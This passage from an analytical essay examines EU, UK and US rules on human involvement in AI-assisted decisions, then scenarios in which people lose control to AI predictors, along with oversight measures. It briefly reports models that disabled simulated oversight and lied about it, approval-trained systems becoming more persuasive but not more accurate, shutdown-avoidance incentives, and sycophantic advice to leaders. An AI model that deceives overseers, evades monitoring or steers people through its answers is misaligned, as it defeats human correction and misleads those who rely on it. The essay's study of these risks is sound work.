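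The text of Article 22 may change. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that EU governments agreed in October 2026 on a negotiating position for wider amendments to the GDPR. The existing article applies until those negotiations produce a law.

### Britain's gap

In the UK, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Article 22A puts the requirement for "meaningful human involvement" into the statute. Anyone judging whether a human was meaningfully involved must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. This factor counts against an agency whose official has little information besides the score.

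The new rules let organisations make most significant decisions automatically, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records, which a housing agency might well hold. In return, Article 22C requires the organisation to tell the person affected about the decision, let them put their side of the case, have a human step in if they ask, and allow them to challenge the result. According to Inside Privacy, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes this as "a right of challenge with safeguards".

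The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from March, says a reviewer should assess a decision while her review can still affect it. She should be able to influence the outcome, have the authority to change it, and take the relevant data into account. She should also have enough training to understand the system's logic and limits. She should review every decision, because cases that a spot check misses get no human involvement. The northern official has the authority but not the training, and four minutes may not be enough to consider the data. The southern official seems to meet all these criteria.

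The households in the southern office therefore get a more careful decision but none of the rights in Article 22C. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) points out that these safeguards don't apply when a person is meaningfully involved, even if AI materially influences the outcome. If the southern official sees a score of 95% before interpreting ambiguous payslips, the score may well affect how he reads them, but Article 22C does not entitle the household to learn that there was a score.

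This is defensible if careful review is the safeguard and the four rights are a substitute for it. It is less defensible if a conscientious reviewer can still miss the system's influence, as most of the analysts in the farming trial apparently did. It also gives agencies a reason to describe their human review as meaningful, since that reduces their duties to the people affected. The ICO's draft asks organisations to record how the reviewer was involved, which at least gives inspectors a record to check.

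The same Act sets a much lower threshold for human involvement in decisions by the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would therefore fall outside that rule if an intelligence officer could have stopped it, even if the officer never opened the file. Ministers can also make regulations on whether certain kinds of case have meaningful human involvement, so what the law covers could change without a new Act.

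### A rule that depends on purpose

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, expressly includes systems that produce predictions in its definition of an AI system, so it covers a pure predictor. Its main duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which include those intended for listed uses in areas such as employment, policing, migration and essential services. One listed use is assessing whether people qualify for public benefits.

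The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) emphasise the purpose intended by the provider, the company or body that develops the system or has it developed. Having people review a system's output doesn't change that purpose, and Freshfields, a law firm, reads the guidelines as meaning that human involvement cannot by itself keep a system out of the high-risk category. The northern and southern offices would therefore get the same answer.

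A provider can still seek an exemption under Article 6(3), which covers systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including because they do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. As Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, explains, the system must be intended for at least one of four limited roles:

- performing a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed
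- detecting patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- doing preparatory work for an assessment

The exemption is never available for systems that profile people, as Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* notes, so the agency cannot rely on it by arguing that its score is only preparation for the official's assessment. For predictors, this exclusion may matter more than the test of material influence, because a forecast about an individual's finances, health or behaviour will usually be profiling, even when its role is small.

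Material influence does matter for systems that don't profile anyone. For example, a tool that finds the relevant pages in a long benefits file might qualify as preparatory. But the provider has to assess the tool's influence before it goes on sale, and that influence depends on how busy officials later use it. BRCC's *When does AI become “high-risk”?* interprets the Commission's draft as making use in practice relevant, including whether decision-makers systematically rely on AI output. A provider that claims the exemption must still register the system in an EU database, though Steptoe reports that 2026 amendments reduce the information it must supply.

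The rules can also cover general-purpose models. Under the Commission's draft, a model's intended purpose includes feasible and reasonably foreseeable high-risk uses if its provider presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. A company couldn't rely on an exclusion in its terms of service if its advertising showed a caseworker using its chatbot to decide benefit claims.

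Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The housing agency would have to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, so the northern office's current arrangement would probably not be good enough.

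None of this applies to the agency yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new starting date for the listed uses, including the oversight duty. Systems already in use by then can remain exempt unless their design changes significantly, but according to the Commission's draft, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The purpose-based test deals best with a score that an official nearly always follows, but the agency could lawfully keep using its system for years without meeting it.

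### "A principal basis" at the US border

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued to US federal agencies in April 2025, requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI. These include an impact assessment, staff training and a chance for affected people to appeal, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive them. According to *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026), a system is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.

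The northern office's score would probably meet this test. The southern office's score may meet it too, although that office could argue that its decisions rest on payslips and phone calls. The memo refers to *a* principal basis, not *the* principal basis, so a decision can presumably have more than one, and the official makes a call only when the score is above 80%.

A dispute over the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) raises the same issue with much more at stake. In its public inventory of AI systems, DHS classified several tools as not high-impact, although they are presumed high-impact under the memo. Froude reports that DHS justified this by saying staff did not fully rely on the tools' outputs when making decisions or taking action.

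One of these tools runs surveillance towers at the border. Cameras scan the landscape, and software detects people, vehicles and animals, estimates whether each detection is likely to be a person, and alerts border agents. The department says the software "merely alerts" agents when something it has been trained to recognise comes into view. On this view, the tower is a sensor that doesn't determine who someone is or whether they have broken the law, and agents decide what to do when they arrive.

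Froude, a research analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward who was writing in a personal capacity, replies that the agents can't watch the whole border and depend on the alerts to decide where to go, so the software determines what they see. Froude therefore regards the alert as the principal basis for sending armed officers, and argues that even an encounter without an arrest can significantly affect a migrant's rights and safety.

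The department's general reason is weak, because an output can be a principal basis for a decision even if officials don't rely on it *fully*. An official could give a score 60% of the weight in every decision and truthfully report that she didn't fully rely on it. The department has a better argument about the towers. An alert plainly helps determine where agents go, but it is much less of a basis for an arrest, which depends on what they find. So the dispute is largely about whether sending agents to someone itself has a significant effect on rights. If it does, the tower is high-impact even if agents carefully consider every arrest that follows.

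Froude also makes the broader claim that people cannot act independently of an AI output once they have seen it. This is harder to accept, because the Wisconsin judge made much the same decisions with risk scores as without them. But the argument about the towers does not depend on this claim. If the software misses a group of people in distress in the desert, an agent's independent judgement won't help them, because nobody will ask for it.

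The department also classifies its own systems, so an agency that wants to avoid the safeguards makes the initial decision about whether they apply. But its inventory is public, so outsiders like Froude can see the reasons and dispute them.

### A duty to check the advice

British public law provides a way to challenge an official's reliance on a score even when her involvement is meaningful. Huq bases this challenge on *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside Metropolitan Borough Council*. Tameside's council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives. After an election, a new council decided to keep them, which meant selecting pupils before the next school year. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The Secretary of State thought the council unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

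The courts found the order unlawful. Lord Diplock considered whether the Secretary of State had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The Secretary of State knew about the teachers' threat but hadn't established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

Huq argues that when AI materially influences a public decision, the duty to inquire should cover the system as well as the facts of the case. Officials should have adequate information about whether the system suits its purpose and how reliable it is, and the more they rely on it, the more they should inquire. A caseworker wouldn't have to understand the mathematics of a neural network. But the northern official, who has read each household's file, doesn't know how often a score above 80% is wrong, so she lacks adequate information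 about the advice she receives.

Lord Diplock's first question also applies here. If the agency trained its model on past cases in which payments stopped for any reason, including missed appointments, the score could predict stoppages accurately without showing whether the household still qualifies, which is the legal question. The hospital made the same kind of mistake when it gave its bed to the patient with the highest risk of death instead of the one who would benefit most.

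The second question can also be hard to answer. The agency might report that 97% of its high scores were correct, but if "correct" means that an official stopped the payments, the figure measures how often officials agreed with the score, not how often the score was right. A reasonable inquiry would need evidence that doesn't depend on the same officials, such as appeal results or an independent check of a sample of households.

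The duty's main weakness is how much it leaves to the authority. Courts have held that the authority mainly decides what to ask and how far to pursue it. They step in only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied that it had the information it needed, so an agency that had commissioned one mediocre accuracy test might survive a challenge. The legal scholar Paul Craig, whom Huq discusses, doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks it is strict enough, because when an authority relies heavily on a system, information about the system's reliability becomes central to a rational decision.

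Craig's worry seems stronger for ordinary benefit cases, where an authority could do a little checking and call it reasonable. A household that has just lost its housing benefit is also unlikely to have the money to challenge that claim. Still, Browne Jacobson, a law firm that advises public bodies, warns that an authority that can't explain the origin, relevance or quality of key inputs may struggle to defend its decision.

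The duty also applies to some forecasts that the other European and British rules don't cover. Article 22 and Article 22C concern decisions about individuals based on their data, so they don't apply when a council builds a levee in the wrong place because of a bad flood forecast. Such a forecast doesn't obviously fit the AI Act's list of high-risk uses either. But the council is exercising a public power, so a court could ask whether it took reasonable steps to find out if the forecast was reliable.

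### Can a reviewer make a bad system acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and challenged the assumption behind most of these rules, that a human reviewer makes a system safer. Green argues that people are often unable to do the job these policies give them. He argues that the requirement then legitimises flawed systems, because an agency can point to the reviewer instead of showing that the system works, and the agency and its supplier can blame the reviewer when the system fails.

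Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of the housing agency's 1,000 high scores were wrong, and that officials were right all 30 times they rejected a score. If the agency was going to use the model anyway, their checks reduced the number of households that wrongly lost their benefit from 100 to 70. But suppose that ministers approved the model only because officials would check every case, and that the old manual checks wrongly stopped 50 households' payments. Then the promise of human review led to 20 more wrongful stoppages, even though officials never wrongly rejected a score.

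Green's argument depends on whether the presence of reviewers leads agencies to adopt systems they would otherwise have rejected, not on whether the reviewers are useless. That effect is hard to measure and probably varies a great deal. Green proposes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. Under this proposal, the public could review the justification before the agency goes ahead.

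There are also good reasons to keep reviewers. Thirty households is a lot to leave without housing support for the sake of a better policy that nobody has adopted. A reviewer can also respond to things the score doesn't measure, as the Virginia judges did when they treated young defendants leniently. And when a reviewer has to give reasons, the household or a court can question those reasons in a way they can't question a probability.

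Careful review is also possible, as the southern office shows, but it's expensive. Reviewing 1,000 cases takes about 67 hours at four minutes each and 1,000 hours at an hour each. An agency that bought the model to save money has a reason to prefer the northern method, and will be tempted to call both methods "human review".

Green's objection applies most strongly where having a human reviewer exempts a system from other safeguards. Articles 22 and 22C exempt a system this way when the reviewer's involvement is meaningful, and the same happened in the DHS inventory under a looser standard. The objection applies less to the AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems in addition to other duties, such as those on accuracy and risk management. Under the Act, the housing agency would have to keep its officials involved and still show that the score was good enough to use.

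## How could people lose control to a system that gives no orders?

A housing agency could comply with every rule on automated decisions and still become unable to manage without its risk score. Its officials might still have the right to reject a score long after everyone at the agency who could assess a household without one had retired.

Whether the agency would then have lost control depends on the definition. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". By that standard the agency would not have lost control, because it could still shut the model down immediately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also counts situations in which people could regain control only at extreme cost. That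 fits the agency better, because the agency might need years to learn to decide cases without the score.

The Safety Report examines whether AI systems are capable of undermining control, whether they have a propensity to do so, and whether their deployment gives them the opportunity. The opportunity depends on how critical the setting is, what channels the system has for affecting the world, and what it is allowed to do. A flood-forecasting system isn't allowed to take any action, but towns may rely on it in emergencies, and the report counts personalised conversation as a channel. Restricting a system to giving answers therefore removes only part of the opportunity.

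Those factors concern active loss of control, in which a system works against its overseers. Passive loss can happen even if the system has no tendency to do this. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes it as people ceasing to oversee a system because its decisions are too fast or complex to follow, or because they trust it and nothing obliges them to check. At the time, researchers had studied these scenarios very little.

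People could lose control to a system that gives no orders in at least three ways. The system might acquire an aim and steer people through its answers. People might come to depend on it even though it has no aim. Or somebody might connect it to tools, so that it can act as well as answer.

### Steering people through answers

Suppose a government relies on one general-purpose predictor for forecasts of every kind. For the predictor to take control by steering, five things would have to be true:

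1. Training has given it an aim other than answering accurately.
2. Human correction would get in the way of that aim.
3. It distorts its answers to serve the aim, consistently and over many questions.
4. People act on those answers.
5. Nobody notices while there is still time to do something about it.

Some ways of rewarding accuracy can also reward a predictor for steering events, but training on people's approval is probably a more direct way to make the first premise true. The Safety Report describes an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became better at persuading the people grading them but did not become more accurate.

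For the second premise, the 2025 report gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch coffee once it is switched off, so it has a reason to make itself hard to switch off. Mathematical models suggest that most goals would give a system this reason. But some of the main models make the false simplifying assumption that a system is equally likely to generalise from its training in any possible way.

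The plan is most likely to fail because it needs many distorted answers, each of which gives reviewers another chance to catch it. Suppose reviewers independently re-estimate one answer in fifty and always recognise a distorted one when they check it. A plan that needs 100 distorted answers would go undetected about 13% of the time, and one that needs 300 about 0.2% of the time. In their case for Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues make the related argument that intention leaves a statistical trace, because a system with an aim reliably reaches an outcome that it would almost never reach by accident.

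This objection is strong against slow plans but weaker when one distorted answer may be enough to cause harm, such as when the question is whether a radar signal is a missile. The same reviewers would miss a single distorted answer 98% of the time. Bengio and colleagues limit their argument to harms that require many errors or very large ones.

A predictor can also steer events without making any error, as the bank's forecaster could by choosing between 15% and 85%. Reviewers who re-estimated the forecast would have to ask why the system gave that true answer and not another, which is much harder to audit.

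There is little direct evidence of steering by predictors. The Safety Report mentions models that disabled simulated oversight after researchers told them to achieve a goal "at all costs", and then made false statements about it. It also mentions a game-playing AI that explained its failure to reply to another player by claiming it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. In both cases, the systems had a goal and could act on it. The first premise is probably false for a narrow flood model or credit score, but nobody can yet rule it out for a general-purpose model that developers have trained on approval and then asked to forecast.

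### Dependence without any aim

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a different problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. Designers automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, then leave those operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails, which is when the work is hardest. Operators who no longer practise lose the skill to take over. Bainbridge noticed that automated plants were working well partly because their operators had learned the process by hand, and warned that later generations would not have that knowledge. So the most reliable systems, which people seldom have to rescue, may need the most spending on training.

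Something like this may already be happening in medicine. In a study cited in the Safety Report, doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI fell by about six percentage points within three months of getting AI support. Three months is a short period, and a before-and-after comparison can't exclude other causes, but if AI support did cause the decline, it did so quickly.

As people lose skill, rejecting a model's advice does more harm. Suppose a river authority's staff, forecasting by hand, catch 80 of every 100 floods, and a new model catches 90. If they ignore the model, they miss ten more floods. After fifteen years without practice, the staff catch only 55, so ignoring the model means missing 35 more. The model could then deteriorate until it missed 40 floods in 100, and the staff would still be right to follow it. Aghion and Tirole's busy manager could at least study a file when she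 had time. The river authority can still veto the model's forecasts, but it would miss more floods if it did.

Even a small amount of extra effort can be enough to weaken people's control over a system. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, also in the Safety Report, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took more work.

An authority unprepared for a flood might get help from its neighbours, unless they use the same model. Suppose ten authorities each use a separate model that misses one flood in ten. If the models err independently, a storm that threatens all ten will on average leave one unprepared, and the other nine can send pumps and boats. If all ten share a model, one storm in ten will leave them all unprepared, with no neighbour ready to help. The average number of missed floods is the same in both cases, so auditing each authority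 separately would not reveal the difference.

The errors of real organisations will fall somewhere between these extremes. The coding agent made the same five choices in 91% of runs, which suggests that sharing a model can produce a lot of agreement. The World Economic Forum opinion article *How AI is rewriting the decisions that leaders need to make* (2026) warns of "frame convergence", in which organisations share assumptions about which problem they are solving and so have the same blind spots.

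#### From one authority to a whole society

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and clerks has a reason to keep them reasonably content. That reason weakens as AI takes over the work. People who have lost economic influence then find it harder to defend their political influence, and the losses reinforce each other even if no AI system resists anyone.

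Much of the argument depends on AI doing people's work, which a predictor doesn't do. A government with excellent forecasters still needs taxpayers and soldiers, so its citizens keep most of their bargaining power. But they could lose their understanding of events to predictors. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to twenty years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore". They could still vote a government out, but they would have trouble telling whether it deserved to lose.

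One objection to Kulveit and colleagues is that people would see the decline coming and use their own AI systems to stop it. This assumes that if each person has an interest in stopping the decline, people will together stop it. *Human empowerment in an AI society*, a post on LessWrong, gives the counterexample of nations in an arms race, which can all lose influence over events in an equilibrium none of them wanted.

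*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum to a similar essay by a writer named Sahoo, raises another objection by questioning whether civilisation was still organised around human flourishing when AI arrived. If it wasn't, AI is less to blame for the decline, but the institutions that are supposed to resist further losses would already be weak.

The claim that people could not recover is the weakest step in the argument. Pilots keep up their skills in simulators, and a river authority that regretted its dependence could hire hydrologists. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) states that several theories imply a threshold beyond which the skills, institutions and political standing needed to reclaim decisions no longer exist. There is no widely accepted way to measure how close a society is to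 that threshold, and the Safety Report describes such society-wide effects as highly speculative.

Recovery probably depends on who else still has the skill. If one authority stops training forecasters, it can later hire from its neighbours or from universities. If every authority stopped in the same decade, there would be nobody to hire, and the people designing a new training course would have to learn the subject from the model.

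### Connecting the predictor to tools

In both accounts the system remains a predictor, but much of the debate about "tool AI" has been about whether people would leave it that way.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the hopeful case in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* in 2012. Google Maps calculates a good route and displays it, and the driver can ignore it. Karnofsky suggested that a much more powerful AI could work the same way. It would calculate which action best served some purpose, then show people the action, its likely effects and the alternatives, and let them decide.

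Yudkowsky replied that year that a map was a poor comparison for harder problems. A driver can judge a route at a glance, but nobody could check a long plan for curing a disease so easily. The system would have to select what to tell people about the plan, and to do that well it would need to model how they would react. His objection is that people could defer to the system and be steered by what it told them, even if nobody gave it tools to act with.

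In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued that AIs that only advise people would give way to AIs that act. The economic reason was that a system that acts on its own will outcompete one that waits for a person to approve each step. The technical reason was that a system that can choose what to read, which calculations to run and which experiments to try will learn more than one that passively receives data, so it will also predict better.

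Turning a predictor into an agent takes very little code. A program lists some possible actions, uses the predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve a goal, carries out the best one, records what happened and starts again. The predictor hasn't changed, but the system as a whole now chooses actions for their predicted results, which makes it an agent.

The designers of Scientist AI intend people to build agents around it, though their safety argument doesn't cover those agents. *AI Safety* (2026) describes one such arrangement, in which a separate program receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes an action, such as installing a software patch. The predictor estimates the action's risks, and another layer permits the action only if those risks fall below limits that people have set.

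Perhaps more often, nobody sets out to build an agent. Suppose a bank's model flags 10,000 suspicious card payments a day. At four minutes each, checking them would take 667 hours, or about 83 people working eight-hour days, while customers wait at the till. So the bank starts automatically blocking any payment that scores above 95%. The model still outputs only a probability, but that output now directly controls payments. The next year, the bank lets the software adjust the threshold to reduce losses. It now has a small agent, although no committee ever discussed building one.

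#### Who was right?

Deployment of general-purpose AI has gone mostly as Gwern expected. A survey in the Safety Report had already counted 67 deployed agents in December 2024. FORSMILE's news digest *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended "dots", its always-on assistant, to paying subscribers worldwide in the first days of December 2026. In the same week, OpenAI and Anthropic both offered agents that customers could run through Amazon's cloud service. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September.

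Gwern's technical argument has also held up. The leading chatbots now often search the web and run calculations before they answer a question, so even a system that people use only for advice may take a fair number of actions before giving it.

But some AI is built for a single purpose. Credit scores and flood models have been in use for decades, and many still output a number for a person to read. Gwern's economic argument is much stronger when speed matters, as when a customer is waiting at a till, than when it barely matters, as when a town has two years to decide about a levee. Karnofsky was also right that tools were possible, since general-purpose chatbots mostly just answered questions at first. Companies later gave them more ways to act because customers wanted work done.

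The argument that conversion leads to a loss of control also assumes that human checks disappear along the way. A bank can keep those checks by requiring a person to approve changes to the threshold, and a coding agent can ask before it deletes anything. But each request for approval uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save, and a person who approves hundreds of actions a day will soon be in much the same position as the benefits official with four minutes per case.

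Of the three ways people might lose control, this one has the most evidence, since companies are plainly connecting models to tools. It may also be the easiest to interrupt, because somebody has to grant the permissions and can later withdraw them, whereas forecasting skills lapse without anyone deciding that they should.

### When the client is a president

Advising heads of government is a hard test case, because they have the most formal authority and are among the least likely to let software act for them. A president who would never let an AI system sign orders might well ask one what a rival will do next.

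In October 2026 Lee Jung-woo, a reporter for the South Korean news agency AJP, asked the computer scientist Joanna Bryson how anyone could tell whether a president was still in control or was just endorsing a machine's conclusion. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, Bryson (2026) replied that there was "no simple way to surveil for good use". She said that the more powerful a person is, the more important it is to surround them with others who can hold that power to account. She also distinguished using generative AI well from making sensitive decisions well. Each skill has its own rules, and a leader who consults a chatbot about a sensitive decision has to follow both sets.

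This answer focuses on the people around the president rather than her state of mind. A ministry's written briefing leaves a record and passes through officials who can object to it, while a private conversation with a chatbot may involve no one else. Even if the advice were identical, relying on the chatbot would still be worse, because no one with a reason to challenge a bad assumption would see it.

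The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo worries more about flattery than about takeover. In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (2026), she warns that AI may amplify leaders' biases, "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". The Safety Report notes that general-purpose models often give answers that match a user's stated preferences. If two presidents in a border dispute each hinted to the same model that the other was bluffing, both could come away more confident that the other would back down.

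Each president in that example keeps her real authority and still gets her own way, perhaps more than before. But she has lost an adviser who might have told her she was wrong. It is odd to call this a loss of control to AI, yet the two presidents could still start a war that neither would have chosen with better advice.

A shared model could give everyone the same answer to some questions and agree with whoever is asking on others, so both concerns can be valid. The coding agents that barely responded to a user's attitude to immigration had a dataset to analyse. A question about a rival leader's resolve comes with much less evidence, so the model has more room to agree with the user.

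Asking more than one model is an obvious precaution. Bryson does this in academic work when an answer is hard to get, and prefers independent models from different countries, much as one would ask colleagues with different backgrounds. If three models each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the president is more confident in the wrong answers because all three models agree.

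A head of government faces a further difficulty that an academic doesn't, because the models most likely to make different errors may be foreign, and questions put to a foreign model can reveal what the leader is worried about. Bryson mentions espionage as something leaders must consider. A rival government that could influence such a model would also have an unusually good opportunity to steer the leader's decisions. Leaders make a few very large decisions, often only once, so one distorted answer on the right day might be enough. The argument that steering needs many coordinated errors is therefore weakest in this case.

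Conversion is less of a threat in this setting, at least outside military decisions that leave only minutes to respond. Dependence is harder to judge. A government with a functioning foreign ministry and intelligence service can compare the model's answer with other opinions, but this protects it only as long as the people in those services form their opinions without asking the same model.

### The November 2026 dispute

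So far it has been reasonable to assume that people want to stay in charge. In November 2026, leaders of the main AI companies argued publicly about whether people should. The Singapore Consensus had already noted that people might lose control by deliberately releasing highly agentic systems.

Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Supporters argue that once AI is demonstrably better than anyone at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational, or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive less if statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

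Mills traced the view partly to remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had told *The New York Times* in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson said that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

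Executives at Meta and OpenAI rejected the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that expecting a handover was "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", and that some people who held this view thought a handover would be good and others didn't.

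Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He distinguished governing from doing particular tasks. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Castro reports that Altman had earlier that month used the words "terrible idea" about a gradual handover.

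Amodei had a "mixed" view of letting AI drive cars, design cancer drugs or write software from start to finish. He thought it would often be desirable and save many lives, but that some deployments might have to slow or stop, including those in which AI builds the next AI too autonomously. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him accusing unnamed rivals of repeating slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" without "actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, agreed with him about the slogans.

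Neither side's record settles the argument. The Straits Times pointed out that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report. His complaint about products has some merit, since OpenAI spent the following week extending an always-on assistant to more people. But FORSMILE also reports that on 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed two principles for capping superintelligence's capabilities and wrote that the company had stopped training and evaluating its most capable model in September. That is more than a slogan, though it limits a system's capabilities without limiting how much people let it decide.

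The executives' stated positions are closer than the headlines suggested. All of them want people to keep formal authority over society, and all of them sell systems that do more and more of the work. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task makes sense for a self-driving car, but it is much less useful for a finance ministry that asks a model for the growth forecast every year and builds the budget around the answer. Ministers still sign the budget, so the ministry has not handed over governance, and it has not automated a whole task either. Nothing Amodei, Altman or Wang said in November would rule out this arrangement.

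## What would oversight of a predictor have to watch?

When ministers base a budget on a model's growth forecast, an inspector has very little to examine. The model has produced a forecast, and the ministers have made the decision, as they are supposed to. Most tools for overseeing AI would flag nothing, because developers built them for systems that take actions.

### Tools that need an act to catch

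*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a paper on supervising AI agents, describes oversight as deciding when an agent may proceed, pause, ask, stop or hand over. Suppose an agent operates the sluice gates on a river. Engineers can allow it to open only certain gates, block any opening that would flood a road, and log every movement.

Suppose a forecaster replaces the agent, and a human gatekeeper decides whether to open the gates. The forecaster publishes a 10% chance of flooding, which no permission or blocking rule would stop. If the gatekeeper leaves the gates shut and the town floods, the forecaster's log will show only that it published "10%" at six o'clock. The forecast had its effect through the gatekeeper's decision, which the log doesn't record. Manheim and Homewood point out that auditing a log works only if auditors can identify what happened, and this log doesn't contain enough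 information for that.

The gatekeeper isn't really the forecaster's overseer either. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) follows Baum and Laux's classification, in which an overseer stands outside a process and can correct it. Someone whose contribution the process needs to produce anything, as the gatekeeper's is, is part of the process. Somebody else therefore has to watch the forecaster.

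*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay on military AI, argues that advisory systems shape how officers see a problem before they start to deliberate. Its remedies include a mandatory human checkpoint, which would often come too late to undo that influence, and a decision log that auditors can read, which suits a predictor better. The essay offers no data on either.

Permissions and action logs are still worth keeping, because an overseer could use them to detect when somebody connected the forecast directly to the gates. The overseer needs other measures for anything short of a direct connection.

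| Measure | What it can detect | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions and action logs | A predictor that somebody has connected to tools | Whatever people do after reading a forecast | Delay at each approval |
| Checks on training data and model selection | Rewards for steering, and records that earlier forecasts altered | Harm from a model with clean data | Access to the developer's files |
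| Accuracy checks | Wrong forecasts | Forecasts that came true because people believed them | Small, once outcomes are in |
| Withholding trials | How far forecasts change decisions and outcomes | One-off decisions and public forecasts | Some people go without a useful forecast |
| Planted errors | Reviewers who approve without checking | Errors that nobody thought of planting | Reviewers' time |
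| A first view on file | Cases where the forecast changed somebody's mind | Influence over which cases arrive | Extra time on every case |

### What went into the model

An inspector can start with the training records, before anyone reads a forecast. For each record, she would check whether somebody had seen a forecast before the outcome occurred, and which model had made it. She would also check whether the developers chose between versions by comparing results from after release. Consequence-invariant training rules out such comparisons, and in experiments by Krueger and colleagues, changing only the selection method was enough to bring out steering.

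Fybish and Susnjak describe how a model's forecasts can affect the data collected later. A lender that approves only applicants with good scores will later have repayment records only for those applicants. If its model underrates some group, the lender stops lending to that group and never gets the repayment records that could reveal the error. In extreme cases, the group disappears from the data. These effects may become visible only after the model has been in use for some time.

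A hospital's data can change for reasons unrelated to its predictive model, such as an aging patient population. The model can also cause changes. A triage model can affect who comes to the hospital, and a readmission model can affect what happens to patients with given symptoms. All three changes look like drift, and the usual response to drift is to retrain the model. An inspector has to distinguish between them to know whether retraining will correct an error or entrench it.

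The evidence for these checks comes more from theory and simulation than from fieldwork. The checks also require files that a hospital buying a commercial model may never see. And a model can do harm even if its own predictions never influenced its training data, as the radiotherapy model did after learning only from patients who fell ill before it existed.

### The blind spot of accuracy

Comparing forecasts with outcomes takes little effort, and every overseer should do it because it is the most direct way to find a model that is simply wrong. But it can't show that a forecast came true because people acted on it, and it penalises a readmission model when its warnings help prevent the readmissions it predicted.

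Checking accuracy only where staff took no action would help an inspector with this problem less than one might expect. Staff tend to act when a case looks worrying, so the cases they leave alone are mostly the ones that looked safe. She needs cases in which nobody saw the forecast, for a reason unrelated to the case, and the simplest way to get them is to choose by lottery which forecasts to withhold.

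### Withholding the forecast at random

Suppose a workplace-safety agency has a model that forecasts each factory's risk of a serious accident, and officials decide which factories to inspect. The model submits a forecast for each of 10,000 factories, and then a lottery picks half of them. Officials see both the forecast and the factory's file for that half, but only the file for the rest. Because the lottery comes after the forecasts, no forecast can depend on whether anyone will read it.

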